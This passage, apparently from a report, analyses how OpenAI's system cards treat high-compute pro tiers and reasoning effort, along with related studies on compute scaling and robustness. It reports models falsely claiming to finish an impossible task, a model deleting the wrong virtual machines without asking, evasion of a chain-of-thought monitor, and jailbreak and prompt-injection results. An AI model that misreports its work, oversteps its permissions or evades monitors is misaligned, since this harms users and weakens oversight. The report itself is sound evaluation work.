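Under the proxy rule, all the results in the behaviour half of the card come from GPT-5.5, and at least two of them are doubtful proxies for Pro's. When Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. As with the questions about missing images, Pro's rate could be higher or lower, depending on whether its selector checks such claims.

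The other is hallucination. On conversations where users had reported factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. But its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. OpenAI reports in its launch post that testers found GPT-5.5 Pro's answers more accurate and significantly more comprehensive than GPT-5.4 Pro's. If Pro also makes more claims than GPT-5.5, its answers could contain more errors in total even if each claim is more reliable.

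Neither result has much to do with catastrophic risk, which may be why OpenAI did not consider them material. They matter more to people who pay for Pro to get answers they can trust.

### The API safeguards of 24 April

OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro out of the API at launch, explaining that "API deployments require different safeguards". It released them there a day later and updated the system card to describe the additional safeguards. The update names both models, which is more than OpenAI had done for GPT-5.4 Pro, but none of the added safeguards is specific to Pro.

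To limit misuse in cybersecurity, companies that build applications on OpenAI's API can attach an identifier for each user to their requests. OpenAI can then act against one user without cutting off the whole application. For customers that do a lot of cybersecurity work, OpenAI either keeps content that its classifiers flag as a severe risk, so that its staff can investigate, or arranges for the customer to share information about threats.

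The identifier is optional, and it mainly helps when an honest company has a dishonest user. OpenAI relies on its ordinary monitoring against an attacker with a direct API account, and that monitoring has the same two-stage design as its biology monitors. OpenAI may also review, restrict or ban accounts that reach certain risk thresholds.

Enforcement thresholds might need to be different for Pro, because a Pro user needs fewer requests than someone who samples GPT-5.5 repeatedly. If the thresholds depend on the number of flagged requests, a Pro user could get more help before reaching them. OpenAI says the thresholds vary by product, but not whether they are lower for Pro.

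OpenAI also changed the card's description of SecureBio's findings without mentioning this in its note about the update. In the original version, OpenAI reported that SecureBio had found stronger guardrails in GPT-5.5 than in its previous leading model. In the later version, it described GPT-5.5's behaviour as consistent with earlier models such as GPT-5.4. A direct comparison was difficult because, according to SecureBio, its refusal results for GPT-5.4 included the effect of OpenAI's safety classifiers, which were switched off for the GPT-5.5 tests.

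The cybersecurity safeguards had a more serious weakness. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that got harmful answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. OpenAI reports that that version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other red-teaming campaigns. OpenAI does not say whether any of the testers used Pro.

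## GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2, June to November 2026, and scores reported by reasoning effort

OpenAI previewed the GPT-5.6 series on 26 June 2026 and released it to the public on 9 July. The series has three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. In the system card, OpenAI reports many results as curves showing scores at several levels of reasoning effort, whereas earlier cards gave a single score. The card also omits OpenAI's statement from April that the standard model's results are strong proxies for those of its pro tier.

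OpenAI had introduced the curves in the June preview card, saying that they give "a fuller picture of what the model can do". They also give some indication of what a pro tier might add. If a score levels off before the highest effort, even longer reasoning will probably add little. If it is still climbing, the top score depends partly on where OpenAI stopped. But varying the effort only changes how long the model reasons, so the curves can't show what several attempts in parallel would add.

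### Where the curves are missing

OpenAI plotted scores by reasoning effort for the four biology tests for High capability and for most of the automated cybersecurity tests. For each of the three biology tests for Critical capability, it gave a single score and no effort level. For VulnLMP, the only cybersecurity test for Critical capability, it gave a written account and no score. OpenAI already treated all three models as High in both areas, so only the Critical tests, which had no curves, could have changed a rating in either area.

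On one of them, the model predicts how well altered versions of a virus shell will package, and OpenAI scores the rank correlation between the predictions and laboratory results. Sol scored 0.529 against an indicative threshold of 0.600, a gap small enough for effort to matter. More effort probably would not have closed it, because GPT-5.5 scored 0.528 and so did the much stronger GPT-6 Astra in September. The limit seems to lie in the task or its data.

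### What one number can hide

ExploitGym, one of the cybersecurity tests in the card, consists of 869 known software flaws. For each, the model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has to build an attack that runs its own code on the target. Partial progress earns no credit. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's launch post, reports that Sol succeeded on 24.9% of challenges with a limit of two hours each and 33.7% with six hours. The extra four hours therefore produced about 76 more working attacks.

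The results table at the end of the post can mislead because OpenAI leaves out the time limits. It lists Sol's six-hour score of 33.7% beside 15.1% for GPT-5.5, its best result under the two-hour limit. The ratio between those scores is 2.2, but when both models had two hours, Sol did about 1.6 times as well. The table is fair only if GPT-5.5 gains nothing from the extra four hours, and the post does not give its six-hour result.

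Other scores hardly depend on effort. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, Sol led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 11.4 points at medium effort and by 13.1 at its best, a difference of only 1.7 points.

More reasoning effort can lower a score. In PostTrainBench Lite, a self-improvement test, the model has five hours and one graphics processor to improve a small open model's results on a benchmark. OpenAI found that at higher efforts its models sometimes optimised too narrowly for the evaluation and performed worse. A curve of scores across effort settings would show such a model's peak, but a single score at the highest setting would understate what it can do.

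### max, ultra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro

With this series, customers could buy extra computation in more ways. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) announced two new settings, max and ultra. Max is a reasoning effort above xhigh, the previous top level, and gives the model more time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise its approach. Ultra runs four agents in parallel by default, each a copy of the model that works through a task with tools.

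Ultra's agents can divide a task and combine their findings, so they may finish one that no single agent would have finished. Ultra could therefore score higher than a single agent's pass@4, which counts the best of four attempts.

The launch post compares ultra with a single agent on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | One agent | Ultra, four agents | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws in browser engines) | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |
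| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |

These gains are modest. On SEC-Bench Pro, ultra found about six more of the 183 flaws than one agent did, a difference that could be due to chance. Sol had scored 25.4 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the same test. OpenAI also ran 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro and BrowseComp but shows those scores only as points on a chart. It reports that adding agents produced stronger results in less time on all three benchmarks.

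The system card also includes SEC-Bench Pro, as one of three cybersecurity tests without a threshold. OpenAI published an ultra result on this test in the launch post, but the card does not mention ultra. The card also does not mention GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, the new pro tier, which went on sale in ChatGPT the same day, although its tables for two of the biology tests include the predecessor, GPT-5.5 Pro, for comparison. The launch post does not explain how Sol Pro works. It says only that Pro and Enterprise users can select it for "the highest-quality results on complex tasks".

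In the post, OpenAI calls ultra "our highest-capability setting", which is almost the Preparedness Framework's wording for the settings an adversary might use. This is a very strong reason to test it. The July cybersecurity tests came close to testing ultra with VulnLMP's large parallel campaigns. The closest biology test was a manual assessment by SecureBio, in which Sol planned a long scientific task and coordinated subagents (agents to which it handed parts of the work). OpenAI published no biology scores for ultra or Sol Pro.

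OpenAI also treated ultra differently depending on the purpose of the document. In the text of the launch post, it announces a record 92.2% on BrowseComp for "GPT-5.6 Sol", but the table shows that this is ultra's score and that Sol alone reached 90.4%. If OpenAI counts ultra's results as Sol's when advertising the model, it should also count them in the safety report.

OpenAI wrote in the June preview, "No evaluation can represent every product configuration", although it was explaining why it keeps looking for jailbreaks after a release. This is true of the many ways developers can combine agents through the API, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out two named products that OpenAI designed itself.

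Everyone who could use GPT-5.6 in the coding product Codex or in ChatGPT Work could turn on the new max setting, including free users, who had Terra. The new ultra setting was available in Codex on the Plus plan and above. Developers could build something similar with a test version of OpenAI's multi-agent feature.

In his review, *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz called the preview card "a light read" and complained that it lacked much of what Anthropic includes in its cards. He still thought it gave a clear and consistent picture of Sol as a substantial improvement over GPT-5.5.

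### The August rule

On 6 August OpenAI put updated versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT, where Plus and Pro users could now set Sol's effort with a slider. Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. The update got its own card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which states a general rule about effort:

- Behaviour tests, such as those for disallowed content and mental health, use the lowest reasoning setting on offer, because most use happens there.
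- Capability tests use the maximum reasoning effort, "to get an upper bound of capabilities".

Scoring behaviour on near-instant answers, as the August rule does, makes sense if the aim is to estimate how often ordinary users get a bad answer. It is less useful to people who pay for more computation. For GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI used the main reasoning model's scores as proxies. The scores under the August rule come from a setting further from a pro tier, and OpenAI no longer claims that they carry over.

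The July card gives a reason to doubt that they would. OpenAI simulated how its own staff would use Sol for coding and found that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, though it still did so rarely. In one real case, a user had allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which its staff use widely. A test at the lowest effort would probably miss that part of the increase.

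The rule suits the August models better than it would suit Codex, because they were for chat, where an overly persistent model has fewer chances to delete anything. It would be a poor rule for ultra, where several agents act at once.

### Upper bound or lower bound?

OpenAI says in the introduction to the August card that maximum effort gives an upper bound. In the section on capabilities, OpenAI repeats its usual statement that the evaluations are a lower bound, as it had in July. Both can be true if they refer to different things. The first seems to mean the highest score across the effort settings of one model. The second compares that score with everything an adversary might try. In order:

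score at low effort ≤ score at maximum effort ≤ best score by any method

The first inequality usually holds, though not for PostTrainBench Lite, and the second is true by definition. Pro tiers and ultra fall somewhere between the last two terms, so even a true upper bound across effort settings would not cover them.

The difference matters because OpenAI uses these scores to conclude that a model has not reached a given level. A lower bound can show that a model has reached a level, but only an upper bound can show that it has not. When a score below the threshold is only a lower bound, the conclusion depends on the size of the gap. In August, Sol scored 5.27% on protein binding, where the threshold is 30%, and 12.55% on DNA design, where it is 90%. A pro tier would need a very large gain, more than fivefold, to reach either threshold.

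OpenAI did not run the virus-shell test on the August models. It treats a model as Critical in biology only if the model exceeds the thresholds on at least two of the three tests, and the August models had already scored below the thresholds on the other two. That reasoning is sound for the settings OpenAI tested, and the margins make it fairly safe for the settings it didn't. OpenAI also skipped the self-improvement tests, because the new Sol's abilities were similar to those of the July version. By that standard, skipping tests would be harder to justify for a pro tier sold as more capable than the standard model.

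### GPT-6 Astra and 64 subagents

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It used ultra in the model's capability tests. The card's introduction and its account of those tests do not mention a pro version of Astra or repeat the proxy statement.

OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the goal of breaking into widely used, well-defended software in a laboratory. Astra worked in the standard Codex software at ultra effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents, 16 times the default number of agents for GPT-5.6. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. In VulnLMP, which OpenAI has now retired, people redirected the campaigns over time.

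Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on the first target, a web browser. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. That took another 12 hours. On the second target, an operating-system kernel, Astra used a previously unknown flaw to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

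These results match OpenAI's definition of Critical capability in cybersecurity more directly than any of the automated benchmarks, most of which use known flaws. The rating therefore depends largely on a high-compute setting. A separate cybersecurity test of a pro tier would be almost pointless, because Astra is already at the highest level and a ChatGPT answer is unlikely to use more computation than 64 subagents working for more than a day.

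Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's targets and software differed from OpenAI's, so compute may not explain why the results differed. Still, a company that relied only on tests like Irregular's could have rated Astra lower.

OpenAI did not publish a run with one or four agents on the same browser. Such a run would show how cheaply an attacker could get the same result, which matters for the safeguards though it could not change the rating.

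The biology results have a different weakness, which is that they can depend heavily on how refusals are scored. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra scored 63.33% when OpenAI gave refusals no credit and 90.00% when it counted them as correct. That gap of almost 27 points is much larger than the gains from ultra in July. When a model refuses this often, differences in its scores across effort levels could reflect changes in how often it refuses as well as in what it knows. For the tests of Critical capability, OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version, which largely avoids the problem.

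Astra's behaviour also followed no simple pattern across reasoning efforts. In one test, OpenAI gave it a hidden instruction to escape a sandbox while a second model monitored its chain of thought. Astra evaded the monitor more often at low effort, and at high effort it tended to reveal the secret task. In another test, OpenAI told Astra about the monitor and instructed it to attack a decoy system. Some of the successful attacks at the highest efforts contained no written reasoning, so the monitor had nothing to read. Testing only at the lowest effort would have caught the first problem but missed part of the second.

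### How much repeated attempts add

SRE-Bench, a new test in the Astra card, measures repeated attempts directly. The model has to work out what 262 compiled programs do without seeing their source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% of them within four attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about the release, gives the single-attempt scores:

| Model | One attempt | Solved at least once in four | Reduction in failures |
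|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 93% |

Sol solved 68.7% of the programs within four attempts. If it had had the same independent chance on every program, it would have solved 96% (1 − 0.441⁴), so it mostly failed on the same programs each time. Even with a perfect selector choosing among them, four attempts by Sol would not have matched one by Astra. Another try could fix most of Astra's remaining failures.

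Sol and Astra came out eight weeks apart, and three more attempts removed more than three times as large a share of failures in the later model as in the earlier one. Developers therefore can't assume that the effect of extra attempts on one model will hold for the next. The gains measured on Sol and Astra are also a poor basis for predicting how much a high-compute setting adds to the GPT-6.2 series, which followed in November.

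## Experiments on how extra compute changes capability and safety results

OpenAI's published comparisons often mix the effect of extra compute with other changes, such as new weights, new tools or a longer time limit. A cleaner experiment varies only the compute budget and keeps the models, prompts and software the same. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran one across several fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. All five researchers are from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that also tested GPT-5.5 before its release.

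### Seven benchmarks with very large budgets

The main experiment used GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic. Each model worked on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. A single run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. That count includes both what the model reads and what it writes, so an agent that rereads a long history at every step quickly uses a million tokens. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary that the model wrote.

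Each model made ten runs per task and could submit up to 999 answers in each run. In five of the runs, the software reported the result of each answer, and in the other five it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. Either way, the run's score was that of its best answer. A second model ended the run early if the first kept submitting the same answer.

McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity tests. Ten models had attempted a set of 71 hacking challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. Five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with a limit of 100 million tokens.

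Scoring the best answer is more lenient than scoring a pro tier, which returns only one. Scores fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or last answer of each run without feedback.

### Gains beyond the usual limits

For each of the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the token limit of typical published evaluations with the score at their own limit. The last column below puts the gains on a common scale, by dividing each one by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget:

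| Benchmark | Usual limit | Limit in the experiment | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
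| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets above the usual limits would improve scores little on either software benchmark, TerminalBench or SWE-Bench Pro. That may be too pessimistic for TerminalBench, because they raised its limit by only 37%. If the score kept rising at the same rate, ten times the budget would add about 9 points, more than the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. The SWE-Bench Pro score does look nearly flat as the budget grows.

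Software agents gain much more from extra compute at the lower end of the range. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points. The usual token limits on these benchmarks are already high enough for agents to achieve most of that gain.

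The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. The experiment used only 12 problems, so the average gain is about one and a half problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were correct and 8.3 points when it was not. The lower figure is a better guide to a pro tier in ChatGPT, which doesn't get that feedback while it is answering.

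### Where scores levelled off

McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving at the token limit if its score there is rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. This is a low threshold, equal to about 0.3 points per doubling. By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the hacking challenges at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

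The other results depended on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models both levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, probably did so because it got stuck, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, probably because it had already completed most of the attack.

Extra compute can also stop helping because the model no longer tries new approaches. Without feedback, over 90% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept repeating an answer. More tokens would not have helped those runs unless something prompted a new approach. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs without feedback used up the whole budget, so a higher limit might have let some of them succeed.

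Newer models generally benefited more from large budgets. They solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in that part of the analysis, were more consistent on five, and used fewer tokens per solution on four. A score at a small fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's capability by more than it understated its predecessor's.

The paper recommends reporting capability over a range of budgets, stating the rules on attempts and feedback, and comparing generations at the same budgets. But of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 42 gave no token limit. These include OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which omitted the limit for their HealthBench scores. The effort curves that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 follow part of the paper's advice, though they vary only how long the model reasons.

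### Ten short runs instead of one long one

Pro tiers spend at least some of their extra computation on parallel attempts, so a second comparison in the paper is closer to how they work. It divides a fixed budget among ten independent runs and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds:

| Benchmark | One run with the full budget | Ten runs with a tenth each |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50% | 78% |
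| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

(HealthBench gives partial credit, so here a success means a score above the median.)

Parallel attempts helped more on knowledge questions than on long tasks. The two sets of questions that models answer without tools gained 28 and 19 points, while the tasks with many dependent steps gained between 3 and 6. A short attempt at a long task often ends before the model has made much progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs outperformed a single run only when the total budget reached at least 23 million tokens, compared with about 23,000 on HealthBench.

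A pro tier's gain over the standard product could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest. It could be larger because a pro tier adds attempts to a standard answer instead of dividing one budget among them. However, the table assumes perfect selection, which could make its figures too high. This assumption matters on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much of this kind of loss on some benchmarks.

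The advantage of ten short runs over one long run shrank in newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. The comparison covered six models, which is too few to establish a trend.

### Cybersecurity at 50 and 100 million tokens

AISI had noticed the effect in cybersecurity before the larger study. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes experiments run alongside the security lab Irregular. Models released since about November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical evaluations allowed. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

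AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold. These figures are hypothetical. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the token budget would add about 18 percentage points.

OpenAI reports a similar finding in the GPT-5.5 card. AISI gave GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow hacking tasks and 100 million on simulated networks, and performance was still improving up to both limits. The card also shows what repeated attempts added on the expert-level tasks:

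| Model | One attempt | Solved at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 90.5% |

The older model did about as well with five attempts as the newer model did with one. The margins of error are 13 to 20 points, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. In a later post, AISI says no model finished The Last Ones, a simulation of the same length, with a budget below 30 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card gives the number of trials for the company's own network simulations but no token limit, so readers can't tell whether the one scenario GPT-5.5 failed was too hard or needed more tokens than it was allowed.

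The token budget matters most on long tasks because an agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. AISI examined the successful runs that used the fewest tokens on 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long one took millions, and AISI estimates that a week of work would take billions. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend.

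AISI also measured how the token limit affects a model's time horizon, here meaning the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The horizon grew only sevenfold with a twentyfold higher limit, so tokens were not the only constraint. The 14-hour estimate warrants some caution because it exceeds the length AISI gives for the longest task in the suite, 12 hours.

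The suite is becoming too easy to show what extra compute adds to the newest models' performance. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 scored only 66.7% on expert-level tasks with a much higher limit, which seems inconsistent unless the two results come from different tasks or versions of the model.

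AISI's large token limits are somewhat reassuring about a pro tier in ChatGPT, because a single pro answer probably uses far fewer than 50 million tokens. The standard model's results at that limit therefore already allow for more computation than such an answer uses. The results are less reassuring about pro models that developers run as agents, because the tier multiplies the computation at every step. Where performance is still rising at 50 million tokens, the results don't show the limit of what such an agent could do.

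Runs with the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average and under $60 at most, according to AISI.

### What carries over to biology

None of the seven benchmarks tests biology, so the effect of extra compute on biology results has to be inferred from similar tests. OpenAI's four biology tests for the High level are sets of questions, so they resemble Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench more than they resemble a long hacking task. If extra compute affects them similarly, a longer chain of thought would add anything from almost nothing to several points, while the best of ten answers would be clearly better than a single answer.

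Whether a user receives that best answer depends on the selector, which can read laboratory advice but cannot test it. Li and Shi, whose programming experiment showed the limits of selection, also tested a judge that could not observe the fault it was looking for. A model shown screenshots of 15 scientific figures rated 14 as perfect, but measuring the layout directly showed that only 3 had no defects. Page layout differs greatly from virology, but the same weakness would explain why GPT-5 Pro gained so little on OpenAI's biology questions.

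GPT-5.5 Pro gained about 7 points in biochemistry, so selection sometimes helps. OpenAI can't predict from the standard model's score whether selection will help.

Best-of-ten scores also measure almost nothing about knowledge on multiple-choice tests, because ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. OpenAI's tests of virology and tacit knowledge are multiple choice, so a best-of-12 score could not stand in for a pro tier's score on them, although it can in cybersecurity. To measure the pro tier's performance on these tests, OpenAI has to run it and score the one answer it returns to each question.

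Longer biology tasks may matter more for future risk, and even the standard model's ability at them is unclear. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 card that SecureBio found a pre-release version scored at or near the top on knowledge tests, above every expert score. On agentic tasks, it did well but no better than models already available, and on one of the two benchmarks it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little. Because the model already outscores the experts on knowledge tests, a pro run on the agentic tasks would be more informative for GPT-5.5 and its successors, preferably with a version that rarely refuses.

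### Longer reasoning and resistance to attack

The proxy claim also covers behaviour, and OpenAI had evidence on this before it released o3-pro. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, published in January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues attacked o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much the models reasoned. They gave the models no special training against the attacks.

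Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a passage of hostile text. In another, it answered a question using a web page where an attacker had planted instructions. On nearly all such tasks, attacks succeeded less often as the model reasoned longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

The study also included a trial with human attackers. Forty red-teamers tried to get o1-preview to break its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level and then tried those prompts on the other four:

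| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest, but there is less evidence of improvement among the higher levels. Prompts from other levels worked about equally well on the top three. Each average comes from 20 prompts, so the increase from 15.9 to 22.6 attempts is only about one standard error if each attempt has a constant chance of success.

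These results suggest that OpenAI's habit of testing the standard model is cautious for jailbreaks. If longer reasoning makes a pro tier harder to attack, the standard model's score understates the pro tier's safety, which is better than overstating it. The rule OpenAI adopted in August 2026 of testing behaviour at the lowest effort seems cautious for the same reason. OpenAI could have cited the study in the o3-pro release note, where it would have been a better argument for relying on the standard model's tests than the fact that the two models share weights.

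### The exceptions

Zaremba and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 25 tries at rewording a harmful request to make its purpose unclear. The attacker usually succeeded within a few tries, however long the model reasoned. They attribute this to the grader, which counted answers as harmful that OpenAI's policies may permit. That is a fair defence of the model, but the attacker still received related information. Requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses are also hard to handle in biology and cybersecurity.

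The model did improve against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, even when the score counted only its worst responses. A developer who tests only with known attacks might therefore see a benefit from extra reasoning that disappears against an attacker who adapts.

At four of the five settings, attacks worked more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in a typical case. The researchers think the model was stuck in unproductive loops. More reasoning improved results on average, but a user who sees an unusually long wait can't assume that the answer is safer.

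Later work on open models supports much of this. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the reasoning length of 12 models between 100 and 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and about 75% with the longest. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every length. OpenAI's proxy claim depends on refusal scores staying flat, as they did here, although these models are much smaller than OpenAI's and the range of reasoning lengths was limited.

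The result reversed when Wu and colleagues told the models that they could call outside services while reasoning, and then planted instructions to make unsafe calls. One model resisted every time with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. The tools were imaginary, so the experiment shows a tendency to write unsafe calls, not actual damage. The finding still matters for pro tiers, which have been able to search the web and run code since o3-pro, because a longer chain of reasoning gives planted instructions more opportunities to trigger an action that a safe final answer would not undo.

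Visible reasoning was another weakness. Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning contained more harmful material, even when the final answer was safe. OpenAI removes most of this risk by hiding its models' raw reasoning, but participants in a public contest extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Manipulated images are another exception. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that in OpenAI's own data, extra reasoning reduced the success rate of one set of image attacks only from 46% to 39%. They suspected that reasoning helps a model only if its training has prepared it for something like the attack. To test this, they retrained the image component of an open model that had gained little from longer reasoning, using manipulated images. Longer reasoning then helped considerably more.

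The attacks made models misread pictures or repeat text the attacker chose, which is different from getting them to give dangerous advice. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that the o1 results apply to every later model and every kind of attack. It is also mildly encouraging for OpenAI, whose models go through a lot of safety training and should be among those that gain from extra reasoning.

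### Parallel attempts and refusals

All three robustness studies varied how long a model reasons. None measured the effect of having software run several attempts and pick one, which is the part of the pro tiers that OpenAI has confirmed. Wu and colleagues list that effect as a question for future work.

In the red-team trial, about 4.4% of attacks succeeded at the highest level of reasoning, compared with 9.1% at the lowest. If a pro tier generated eight independent responses at the highest level and always chose a full answer over a refusal, an attack would succeed about 30% of the time (1 − 0.956^8). In that worst case, selecting among responses would more than cancel the benefit of longer reasoning.

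### Which tests to rerun for a pro tier

For a tier that spends several times more compute than the standard product, the experiments support a different treatment for each kind of test:

| Test of the standard model | Use for the pro tier |
|---|---|
| Hacking tasks with a larger total budget than the tier uses | Can stand in |
| Best of 12 or more attempts, where software can check success | Can stand in if the tier makes no more attempts and does not lengthen them |
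| Long agentic tasks with a small or unstated token limit | Rerun with a larger budget, on either version |
| Biology questions scored on single attempts | Rerun on the pro tier |
| Refusals of plainly harmful requests | Probably stands in for longer reasoning; check a sample for the effect of selection |
| Attacks by someone who adapts, or through tools | Rerun on the pro tier |

The effort spent on a rerun should depend on how far the standard model's score is from the threshold. In these experiments, where extra compute helped at all, roughly ten times the compute commonly raised scores by 5 to 20 points. GPT-5.5 scored about 14% on DNA design against a threshold of 80%, so no pro run is needed to show that it is below the threshold. A model that scores within 20 points of a threshold should be rerun with pro compute unless its score has already stopped rising with more compute and the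 best of several attempts is no better than one.

Rerunning cybersecurity evaluations would be affordable. Running each of AISI's 71 challenges five times would cost about $3,600 at the average price AISI reported. With a pro tier at six to twelve times the token price, the same runs might cost between $20,000 and $45,000, if the model used as many tokens per run.

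## How Google, xAI and Anthropic documented their high-compute modes

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, seven weeks after o3-pro. Like a pro tier, it follows several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google ran its full set of severe-risk tests on Deep Think and published a separate 20-page card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Deep Think reached a warning threshold for weapons of mass destruction that the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached.

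Google's later modes and those of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got less documentation:

| Product | Document | Severe-risk tests in the high-compute setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Its own card | Full set, with scores |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (late 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro card | Run, but reported in one sentence |
| Upgraded Deep Think (February 2026) | None at release, then the Gemini 3.1 Pro card | Full set, in summary |
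| Grok 4 Heavy (July 2025) | Not mentioned in the Grok 4 card | No published results |
| Grok 4.20 multi-agent mode (April 2026) | Grok 4.20 card | None; behaviour tests only |

### The threshold that Deep Think reached

Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. Each level has a lower alert threshold, meant to warn that a model is approaching it. At the time, a model reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it could significantly help an attacker with few resources, enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties.

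| Risk area | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Below the alert threshold | Alert threshold reached |
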